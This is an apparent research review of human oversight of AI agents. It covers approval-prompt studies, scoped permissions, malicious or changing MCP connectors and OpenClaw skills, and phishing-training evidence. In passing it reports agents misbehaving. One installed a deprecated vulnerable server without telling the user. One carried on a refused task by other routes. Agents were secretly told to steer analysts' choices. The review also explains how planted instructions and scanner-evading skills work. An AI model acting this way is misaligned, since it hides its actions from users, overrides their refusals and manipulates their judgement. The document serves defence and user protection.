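| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined consequence spelled out | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

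People blocked many more harmful requests when they could see what the agent had done and what they had originally told it. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, that improvement could be due to chance.

Set side by side, the three experiments look less contradictory:

| Study | How common bad requests were | What people read | Bad requests blocked |
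|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after more than 50 harmless ones | A technical command | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | A plain sentence, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | A brief summary without the background | 45.0% |

Yan's participants saw a questionable request every few prompts, which gave them a reason to keep reading that Anthropic's testers didn't have. They could also understand each action at a glance. They had just answered questions about purchases, posts and deletions that "you didn't ask for", which hinted at what to look out for, and Yan told them their job was to supervise the assistant. Anthropic's testers thought their job was to write code, so each prompt interrupted their work.

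Fatigue explains only part of the gap, since Anthropic's testers blocked just 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. No one has yet varied the number of bad requests while keeping everything else the same, so it is unknown how much of the rest comes from the rarity of bad requests and how much from their wording. Harmful requests are also rare for everyday users of agents, but a good product can describe them as plainly as Yan did. Users of such a product would probably do better than 14% and worse than 60%.

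More informative prompts also have drawbacks. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that people behave as they did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Over 10,000 requests, replacing the short description with the fullest version would stop about three more harmful actions, but users would also refuse about 580 more useful ones and take 47 more hours. Real users would soon learn that most requests are harmless and refuse fewer, but they would probably also approve more of the harmful ones. Detailed prompts therefore make sense for large payments or confidential files, but not for every calendar entry.

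### Approvals with limits

Most prompts give people a poor choice between being asked again and permanently allowing a whole tool. ConLeash, a system by Li, Khabra and colleagues, instead lets a user permanently allow an action within a boundary, such as sending files from one folder to one recipient. It asks again when the agent steps outside that boundary.

The ConLeash study tested 16 people, most of whom used agents at least weekly. Only three said they normally read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" just to get rid of them. Participants chose a permanent but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and a permanent, unlimited one in 13.3% with an ordinary interface. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's later actions, which then needed no prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

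These results show that people will use narrower permissions, but they don't show whether doing so reduces harm. The researchers don't report how often participants refused when the agent crossed a boundary and ConLeash asked again. One of the researchers also watched every session by video, which may have made participants more careful than usual and more polite about the product. With the ordinary interface, participants clicked "Always allow" far less often than their own habits would suggest.

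In Yan's study, participants had to write a rule for all spending or all messages before they knew what the agent would request, and most put off the decision. The ConLeash users instead made their rules when they had a real request in front of them, for a particular file and recipient. Deciding that an agent may always send sales brochures to one customer is easier than deciding how it should treat messages in general.

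ConLeash also enforced limits that participants typed in their own words, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. It handled 45 of 48 limits correctly and failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". Unlike an instruction typed to the agent, these limits became fixed rules outside the model that does the work.

### The decisions people make well

The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with plans than with single steps. This fits how they divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Users have opinions about the goal and can check a plan against it. But people also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

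An agent can also influence larger decisions. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one of two reasonable methods at four points in the analysis. Analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected without influence. Those who had already stated a different preference switched in 60% of cases. Users are therefore in a stronger position if they decide what they want before they read the agent's proposal.

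People judge approval requests best when there are few of them, the consequence is clear without technical knowledge, and they can compare it with something they asked for. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action were most resistant to the public post, which nearly four in five refused. People do worst with a long series of technical requests that are almost all harmless, so it makes sense to leave those to automated review and fixed limits, and to keep approval prompts for payments, permanent deletions, public posts and messages to new recipients.

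If an agent never needs to read private messages, "never" is a better setting than "ask", even though "ask" sounds like a safe compromise. In Yan's simulated day, "never" would have stopped every attempt to read private data without blocking anything the tasks required, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent stopped asking after several refusals but carried on with the task, leaving the programmer unsure whether it had respected the limits. Agents often try another way when a user denies an action, which is helpful if the user objected only to the method. A user who objects to the result should say so in the denial and, if the risk is serious, switch off the tools that could produce it.

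## Whether a tool checked at installation stays safe

"Install only trusted tools" is common security advice, and Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw includes a version of it. The advice works only if users can recognise a trustworthy tool and the tool doesn't change much after they check it.

### What a user can check

Someone who can't read code can still look at a tool's publisher, its directory listing, the permissions it requests, and its ratings or download count.

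| Check | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Whether the service that holds the data also made the tool | Whether the publisher is honest, or has lost control of a release |
| Directory listing | That the directory accepted the tool | That anyone examined the code, then or since |
| Requested permissions | The most the tool can do with the account | What it will do, or which AI account gets the access |
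| Ratings and downloads | That other people installed it | Whether it leaks data, or whether anyone still maintains it |

The publisher is the most useful thing to check if the user starts from the service's own website. A connector that Dropbox links to from its help pages almost certainly comes from Dropbox, while a search result with "Dropbox" in its name could come from anyone. But even a genuine publisher can lose control of a release. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?*, two unauthorised versions of a Microsoft package for building agents appeared in a public software registry in November 2026. Both contained code that steals login details, although Microsoft said that code was not in its source repository.

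A marketplace listing is often weak evidence that a tool is safe. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and that only GitHub's registry blocked it. Users who can read code can't confirm that a remote server is safe by checking its public repository, either. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a researcher at OX Security points out that the server can run different code.

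A consent page lists the requested permissions but may not show which AI account will receive them. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* explains that Slack's page looks the same whether the user is signed in to a work or a personal Claude account. An employee with both open in different browser windows could accidentally give the personal account access to the company's messages. Checking which Claude account is signed in before connecting takes a few seconds and prevents this mistake.

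A tool can have many downloads even if nobody maintains it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a group of retired MCP servers with more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. The security company Glow found four serious flaws in such servers, including one that could let a planted instruction run any command on the user's computer. The maintainers don't plan to fix it. In nearly all the sessions Glow examined, the agent had apparently picked the old server from memory. One agent looked the package up, saw that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user. People should therefore choose connectors themselves instead of telling an agent to set one up.

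### How often connectors change

PromptArmor tracked live connectors for six weeks, from mid-May to the end of June 2026, for *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed in some way. The two catalogues together listed only about 1,440 connectors in early May, so many of the 2,517 were probably added partway through and had less time to change. The rate for established connectors may therefore be higher than 37%.

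The nine minutes in the title are the average gap between changes across both catalogues, not between changes to a single connector. There were about 6,700 changes in six weeks. Datadog, a service for monitoring software, accounted for 310 of them, while 63% of connectors didn't change at all.

Dropbox's connector changed in several ways:

| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
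| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds its own instructions for the model | No | Yes |

The zero in the fourth row is odd because a connector needs some permission to read files. Dropbox may just have started listing scopes it already used.

Most of these changes are ordinary product development. People who use an agent to find files in Dropbox will eventually want it to save files there too. PromptArmor doesn't report that any of the 931 connectors turned malicious, and it sells monitoring for such changes, so it has a reason to present every edit as a risk. But even a harmless new tool adds to what a planted instruction could make the agent do.

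By PromptArmor's figures, about 2% of read-only connectors gained write tools in six weeks: 21 connectors, when the number without write tools was roughly 800 at the start of the study and 1,300 at the end. The 21 are under 1% of all connectors, but that total includes many that could write from the start. If the 2% rate continued, a read-only connector would have about a 16% chance of gaining write tools within a year, and someone with ten of them would have an 83% chance that at least one did. Both catalogues were growing unusually fast at the time, so the long-term rate may be lower.

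Other changes are harder for a user to see. Makers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the inputs of 664 tools. A tool that used to need only an email address might now also take a name and phone number. ChatGPT also added a field for a connector's general instructions to the model, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. One of them, Aleph, uses it to instruct the agent to send feedback whenever a tool returns wrong or misleading results. The feedback is probably meant to improve the product, but it could include whatever the user was working on.

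### A mail connector that began copying messages

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let agents send mail through Postmark, an email service for businesses. A developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address linked to the developer.

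The developer published the package on 15 September and released the harmful version two days later, according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*. Koi presents the case as a betrayal of long-established trust and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful, but this package had been out for only two days. Waiting a few weeks before installing a new tool would have been enough to avoid it.

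The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth of those copies in use, and guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before the package disappeared at a little over 1,643. Automated systems make many npm downloads, so the true number of victims could be well below Koi's estimate.

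Starting from Postmark's own website would have worked as a check. Paubox reports that Postmark said it had no connection with the package. Looking up the developer would not have helped, because he used his real name and had a respectable record of other projects. Checking the permissions would not have revealed the problem either, since a mail tool has to be able to send mail, and adding a blind copy requires no further permission.

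The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed on people's computers could keep leaking mail until users learned about the leak and removed them.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

Attackers on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, published skills that were malicious from the start. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. The skills had ordinary names such as "youtube-summarize-pro".

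Other counts differ. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a later total of 1,184, all from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. A high count can therefore come from only a few attackers. They could upload so many skills because anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. Snyk, another security company, found no security review of skills and no default sandbox to contain them.

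OpenClaw's creator responded within days by adding a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. That helps later users, but someone has to notice a problem first. A careful non-expert could have noticed the fake prerequisite, because a skill for summarising videos has little reason to make its user download a separate program from an unfamiliar site.

Skills seem less likely than connectors to change after installation. They are usually static files that the user has to update by hand, according to a Noma Security white paper cited in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). But a static file can still tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page. In June 2026 the security company AIR tested this with a harmless-looking skill, which got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, as Constantin (2026) reports in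 *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. The linked content was harmless when the scanners checked the skill. AIR changed it after the skill had passed every check, as Hoppe (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*.

### Harmful from the start or harmful later

Infosecurity Magazine reports figures from OX Security that help to show which pattern is more common. OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers and skills, and looked more closely at the suspicious ones. The percentages are easy to misread because they don't all describe the same group:

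| Finding | Group it describes |
|---|---|
| 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious |
| 44% contained instructions to send data out | Skills, apparently only the flagged ones |
| OX could identify an owner for 70% | MCP servers, but either all of them or only the flagged ones |
| 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure | The same uncertainty |
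| 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed | Only malicious components, probably MCP servers |

The last figure means that most malicious MCP servers had no clean period that OX could see, not that 82% of all MCP servers are malicious. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two servers that fit this pattern. Both were for checking loyalty points on cryptocurrency exchanges, and they installed malware as soon as an agent started them, before it had called any tool.

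This somewhat weakens the worry about later changes and makes a check at installation more valuable than a reader of PromptArmor's figures might expect. But "first observed" may not mean first published. If a server turned harmful in May, OX would have found it already harmful in July. Some attackers also hide from researchers. Pillar Security describes a 2026 campaign in which remote servers showed their malicious descriptions only under certain conditions, so a reviewer could easily see a clean version.

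Counting tools also treats a failed scam the same as a popular tool that later harms thousands of users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, and that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Many of those downloads may have been harmless, but a tool with a clean history can reach far more people than one that steals at first launch.

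As checks at installation improve, tools that turn harmful later make up a larger share of the malicious tools that get through. Suppose that 82 of 100 malicious tools are harmful from the start and 18 turn harmful later. If a user's checks catch half of the 82, 59 malicious tools remain, and 18 of them (31%) are ones that turn harmful later. If the checks catch 90% of the 82, about 26 remain, and those 18 make up more than two thirds of them.

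### Updating and standing still

Programmers sometimes try to keep a tool from changing by fixing it to one version, but this can fail without the owner noticing. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that a server in the security company Corelight's lab ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks, although its settings named a single release. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions. Corelight then froze five servers completely, and they ran the same packages at each of 457 launches over two weeks.

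A frozen tool doesn't receive security fixes, however, so it keeps every flaw that researchers later discover and can become unsafe without changing, as the retired servers did. But a user who accepts every update risks installing a hijacked one.

Most people can't manage this trade-off themselves. The best choice for them is usually a connector run by the service that already holds the data, because the service maintains it and no new company gets access to the data. For example, Dropbox's own connector adds less risk than a stranger's because Dropbox already has the user's files. The user can't verify the connector's code, but they already couldn't verify the code Dropbox uses to handle their files.

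### What happened with browser extensions

Browser extensions raised the same problem years earlier. They can often read every page a person visits, and browsers update them automatically. In 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it to an unknown buyer. The new owner added suspicious code, and in February 2021 Google removed the extension from its store and disabled it in people's browsers. Users who had checked the original developer had made a sound decision at the time, but that developer no longer controlled the extension.

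An attacker can also take over an extension without buying it. InstaTunnel's *Chrome Extension Supply Chain Attack* describes how this happened to the data-security company Cyberhaven in December 2024. Attackers tricked an employee into approving a malicious app on a genuine Google consent page, which let them publish a harmful update under Cyberhaven's name. The update reached users' browsers automatically, and Cyberhaven removed it about a day later.

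Google has responded by removing bad extensions and, in some cases, asking users for fresh consent. If an update needs a permission that carries a new warning, Chrome turns the extension off until the user accepts it. Since 2023 Chrome has also alerted users when an installed extension disappears from the store. But asking for consent again doesn't stop an extension that can already read every website, because it needs no new permission to start stealing data, and postmark-mcp didn't need one either.

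MCP servers can change owners with even less notice. OX Security examined 5,095 server addresses and found six on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. An AI company can remove a bad connector from its own directory, but it has less control over a server that someone added by hand.

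### Which products ask again

Workplace accounts offer the best protection against new tools. OpenAI says that ChatGPT administrators who choose custom settings for an app can enable all actions added later, enable only read-only ones, or disable them all. Some apps don't support this control. For custom apps on Enterprise and Edu plans, OpenAI leaves new actions deselected by default when an administrator refreshes the list. Anthropic says that an organisation's owners can set each tool in Claude to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users can't override the choice.

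These settings help only if an administrator uses them well. Dartmouth reviews an app once, then lets others install it without another review unless its scope changes. If "scope" means permission scope, this rule would miss most changes. PromptArmor counted 86 new permission scopes, so at most 86 of the 931 connectors that changed could have requested a new scope.

There is less to report for personal accounts. PromptArmor says changes rarely come with notice or a new request for consent. If a connector needs wider access, the account provider normally asks the user to approve it, but makers can add tools and rewrite descriptions within the access they already have. Companies sometimes announce changes where few users will look. In a community forum post, *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, OpenAI said the four apps had gained new actions, including some that can write. It warned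 that users might need to reconnect Box, Notion and Linear, but the warning didn't include Dropbox.

Individual Claude users can at least see which tools a connector currently offers. Wheelhouse, which makes a connector, explains that the settings page sorts its tools into "Read-only" and "Write/delete" and lets users choose whether each tool runs automatically, needs approval or is turned off. Wheelhouse also says it can usually refresh a user's list of tools remotely, so the list can grow without the user doing anything.

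### What a periodic review can achieve

Every few months, users can open this list, disconnect anything they no longer use, and look for unfamiliar tools under "Write/delete". They can turn off any tools they don't need and require approval for the rest. A Dropbox user who did this in July 2026 could have found the new destructive tools and restored the connector to roughly what they originally chose.

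A review is much less likely to catch an attack. A hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours, as Help Net Security notes, so someone who checks every three months will almost certainly miss it. A list of tool names also doesn't show changes to a tool's description or to code on a remote server, and it would have looked the same after postmark-mcp began sending blind copies of users' emails.

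Disconnecting tools is therefore the most valuable part of the review, because it doesn't depend on the user spotting a change. At the rate PromptArmor observed, cutting ten read-only connectors to three would reduce from 83% to 41% the chance that at least one gains write tools within a year. Disconnecting tools would also protect the user from changes that no settings page shows, as long as they revoke the old connectors' access at the account provider and uninstall any servers on their own computer.

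## Whether security training and advice change behaviour

Advice to disconnect unused tools protects only the people who follow it. Few researchers have tested whether teaching people about AI connectors changes what they do, but researchers have studied the same question about phishing for about 20 years. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link in one sees a web page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it next time, a method called embedded training. The employer records every click, so researchers can measure what people do as well as what they know.

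### Fake phishing emails at a large company

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment that the university ETH Zurich ran with a company whose staff work in offices, shops and logistics. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Some emails led to a page with a password form. Others had an attached document with instructions to turn on macros, small programs that can install malicious software.

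Half of the employees saw a training page if they followed the email's instructions. The page showed the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but they could close it straight away. The other half never saw the page.

| | No training page | Training page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on fake phishing emails | 3,087 | 3,593 |
| Passwords entered or macros turned on | 2,155 | 2,730 |
| People who clicked on two or more emails | 647 | 801 |

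The training was meant to reduce clicks, but the half with the training page clicked 16% more often. The absolute difference was small, at about 6.1% of emails compared with 5.2%.

One possible explanation is that the training page reassured employees. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some HAT-Lab participants also took warnings as reassurance. But only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

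The company also tested warnings above the fake emails. A third of employees saw a one-sentence notice that the email looked suspicious. Another third saw a longer notice with reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address, and the rest saw no warning. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short notice and 1,289 for the long one. The short notice cut clicks by nearly two thirds, and adding reasons made no significant difference.

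That is probably close to the best result a warning can get, because the company put these notices only on its fake phishing emails. A real filter would also flag some harmless messages, and people might learn to ignore its warnings, as many did with certificate warnings. It could also warn people only about emails it identified as suspicious.

### Staff reports as an alarm

Employees could also report suspicious emails with a button in their email program. Over the 15-month experiment, 4,260 participants used it at least once, and reporting didn't slow down. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

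Staff reports of suspicious emails were accurate enough to be useful. About 68% were correct, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. An automatic filter sorted them first, so the IT department had about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, the reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns, which together had sent the company 28,830 emails.

Reporting works even if most people miss the attack, because the users of a popular connector can protect one another. If a malicious connector has 10,000 users and 3% of them recognise and report it, the AI company receives 300 reports, though it still has to read them and act. In the experiment, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more, so an AI company might get more reports if it told users what it had found. Reporting helps less with an agent's one-off mistakes, such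 as answering the wrong invitation, because other people may never see the same mistake and the agent's only supervisor has to notice it.

### A reminder instead of a lesson

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effects of the different parts of embedded training. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company each received three fake phishing emails. After a mistake, some saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second mistake would mean compulsory training, and a control group got neither.

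The results cover people who made a mistake early enough to face another test:

| Response to the first mistake | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email contained no lessons about phishing but worked about as well as the training page. Adding the page to the email had no measurable extra benefit. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. The data fit that conclusion, but the last column is based on only ten people in the control group and one or two in each of the other groups. The email also included a threat and involved the manager, so the study didn't test a simple reminder by itself.

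Other changes made little difference. Sending people to the training page a day later worked as well as showing it immediately. Rewarding each correct report with a box of chocolates didn't increase the number of reports. Compulsory training didn't measurably help the people who had already failed twice, although there were few of them.

The researchers also interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests. Almost none had gone through the training material, often because they were too busy or closed the page once they realised it was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the rules. They had fallen for the emails because they were working through a full inbox quickly. Many people go through an agent's approval prompts in the same way.

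### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at a US medical centre. The researchers randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and, over eight months of 2023, sent them fake phishing emails drawn from a set of ten. Anyone in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and each type came in a general version and one about the email the person had just fallen for.

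The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The effect is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. A fake Outlook password reset drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a fake notice of a change to the holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails.

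Most people barely looked at the training. They closed between 37% and 51% of the pages immediately, depending on the type, and completed only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. But people who finish an exercise may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that if this explained the difference, people who finished a page of advice should also have done better, and they didn't. This is a reasonable argument for interactive training, though a trial that got a random group of people to finish the exercise would be more convincing.

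Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it almost a year earlier. The researchers take this as a sign that the course didn't help, since earlier studies found that the effects of such training fade within months. But there was no untrained group to compare them with, and a small but lasting benefit would have produced the same pattern.

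### Why some studies find much larger benefits

Some studies are far more positive. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees for a year and reports that regular fake phishing emails with immediate feedback reduced susceptibility to phishing by 52% within six to eight months. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful phishing attempts, so they may have the most to learn.

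A fall in clicks over time is hard to compare with the 1.7-point difference at UC San Diego Health, where trained and untrained people received the same emails in the same months. If an employer sends the holiday-policy email in January and the password reset in June, clicks will drop by more than 90% even if nobody has learned anything. Clicks can also fall during holidays, because people ignore email while they are away.

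Attention to training also differs between studies. Laboratory volunteers have spent up to 15 minutes on anti-phishing training, whereas over half of the sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds. The time between tests may matter too. Lain and colleagues found a benefit when the fake emails arrived a few weeks apart but none when eight emails were spread over 15 months, as one would expect if training works as a reminder that soon wears off.

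Researchers also measure different outcomes. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of security training. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between groups in standard deviations, so that studies with different scales could be compared:

| Outcome | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, attitudes and similar | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
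| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a *d* of 1.02 means the average trained person scores higher than about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour, the figure would be about 64%. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Prümmer as saying the field has become "extremely good" at changing what comes before behaviour, but not the behaviour itself. But the interval for behaviour is wide, so the average effect could be anywhere from zero to quite large. A good quiz score after a lesson on connectors would be weak evidence that someone will refuse a harmful request a month later.

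The design of a training page may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that a click followed by training raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

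By their higher estimate, the increase almost disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious emails and also either appealed to emotion or offered a rule of thumb. Pages that marked up the clues in the email did slightly worse than those that didn't. A concrete action is plausibly easier to remember than a set of clues, but everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click. The pages with those features also belong to campaigns numbered 9 or higher. If campaigns were numbered in the order they were sent, staff may have had more practice by then.

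The randomised trials suggest that the effect of ordinary embedded training lies between slightly harmful and slightly helpful. All of them tested whether people could keep spotting rare bad emails among many good ones. Supervising an agent requires the same kind of alertness, so the results are a reason to expect little from lessons in vigilance. They are much weaker evidence about teaching a single action that keeps protecting users after they have forgotten the lesson, such as switching off a connector's "send" tool.

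### Too much advice, in no clear order

Written advice reaches far more people than workplace training. In a study published in 2020, Redmiles and colleagues found 374 different security and privacy recommendations in 1,264 online documents, and had 1,586 users and 41 security professionals rate them. Users found most of the advice reasonably clear and thought they could follow it, but there was too much of it. The professionals considered 89% of the recommendations effective, and between them they put 118 among the top five things a user should do.

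Asking experts to be brief doesn't produce agreement either. Reeder and colleagues (2017) asked more than 200 experts for the three most important pieces of advice for someone who isn't good with technology, and received 152 different ones. Each expert's answer was sensible, but a reader who consulted several would have ended up with a long list and no idea where to start.

Old advice also stays in circulation. In November 2025 a group of security specialists started a campaign against what they call "hacklore", tips that sound prudent but no longer match how people get hacked. They want organisations to stop telling people to avoid public wifi, QR codes and public phone chargers, or to change passwords regularly. Public wifi was more dangerous before nearly every website encrypted its traffic. Adams and Sasse had found by 1999 that frequent password changes led people to write their passwords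 down. The campaign instead recommends installing updates, using strong passwords and a password manager, and turning on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code or a physical key.

Advice about agents could go out of date even faster. For example, Anthropic's rule about when Claude asks before deleting files gained an exception within weeks. Advice that depends on one product's behaviour therefore needs a date and regular checks, while advice to give an agent less access should last longer.

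### What public guides to AI ask of people

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre publishes a guide to AI for everyday users. Its practical steps contain 25 items, if each bullet point, rule of thumb and tip counts as one. A non-expert could carry out about 21 of them:

| What the guide asks people to do | Items | Realistic for a non-expert | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep private details out of prompts | 6 | 6 | Sound reasoning, since a chatbot can't leak what it never received |
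| Check the AI's suggestions before acting | 3 | 2 | Weak, since HAT-Lab participants who said they often checked AI output noticed no more attacks |
| Choose lower-risk uses | 5 | 5 | Reasoning only |
| Secure accounts and devices | 3 | 2 | Good for multi-factor authentication and updates |
| Check AI devices and toys | 4 | 2 | Reasonable precautions, mostly unrelated to agents |
| Respond when something feels wrong | 4 | 4 | Good for calling the bank quickly, reasonable for the rest |

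The other four pieces of advice are vague or need technical knowledge. One is to be careful with suggested links and another is to avoid suspicious downloads, with no explanation of how to recognise a bad one. The other two involve using a device's administration pages and finding out where it stores voice recordings. The guide also refers readers to a list of five security steps and another of ten safety tips, which brings the total to 40.

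A bigger problem is that the guide's steps are about chatbots. It explains that prompt injection matters most when an AI is connected to files or tools, but none of the 25 items covers what to connect, which permissions to grant or how to disconnect a tool. Someone could follow all of them and still let an agent send and delete everything in their mailbox. Keeping bank details out of prompts doesn't help much if the agent can find them in old emails. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do once the user has signed it in.

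The six pieces of advice for individuals in Singapore's OpenClaw advisory fit agents much better. Non-experts can manage the three that limit what the agent can reach, and these three have the best support. Deciding which actions need approval is also realistic, but experiments on this have had mixed results. Most people can install updates, but few know how to replace access keys or check where a skill came from.

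AI companies' guides rely more on users paying attention. Anthropic's advice on unverified connectors includes one simple rule, which is to choose "Allow always" only for trusted tools. Anyone can follow it by never choosing that option for an unfamiliar tool. The rest of that advice, like OpenAI's for developer mode, depends on users staying vigilant over time, which phishing training has struggled to achieve.

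### A flight simulator for AI users

Li and colleagues argue that people learn more from experience than from advice. They propose a "security flight simulator", where users would encounter a misbehaving agent that can't do real damage, and offer HAT-Lab as a prototype. Among participants who noticed an attack after seeing the persistent reminder or the interrupting alert, over 90% said they would be more careful in future.

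Nobody checked whether they were, and participants' earlier claims about checking AI output had not reliably predicted who noticed attacks. The 90% figure is also based on few people, at most about 45 in either group. The paper's introduction attributes it to "deceived users", but the results section applies it to those who noticed something, who were the least deceived.

Many HAT-Lab participants who missed an attack trusted agents more afterwards, so a simulator that left people to work out the attack for themselves could do harm. To avoid this, a simulator would have to show everyone what had happened. Li and colleagues explained the attacks to all participants at the end, but they don't report what effect this had.

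Fake phishing emails already let people make a mistake safely and then explain it, but large trials have found little benefit. Supporters of this kind of training can point out that office workers spent only a few seconds on the explanation, while a HAT-Lab session took about 40 minutes. There is some hope in the better results among people who completed interactive training, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that programmers fixed more flaws after seeing how their earlier work had done. In HAT-Lab, people who had run into problems with AI before, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for the rest. Those problems may have taught them to be careful, but people who were already careful may also have been more likely to recognise a problem.

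A good test would randomly assign new users to a simulator session, a one-page list or nothing. Over the following months, the researchers would insert harmless test requests into the approval prompts of the users' real agents and count how many the users refused. They would also need to count refusals of useful requests, since a frightening simulation might lead people to reject everything.

A simulator may be more useful for practising what to do than for learning to spot attacks. Lain and colleagues (2024) suggest replacing surprise phishing tests with drills in which staff are asked to report an email labelled as a test. An AI company could offer a five-minute drill where a new user stops a run, denies a request and disconnects a practice tool. The drill wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and users would learn where the controls are before they needed them.

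### Advice for a new connector user

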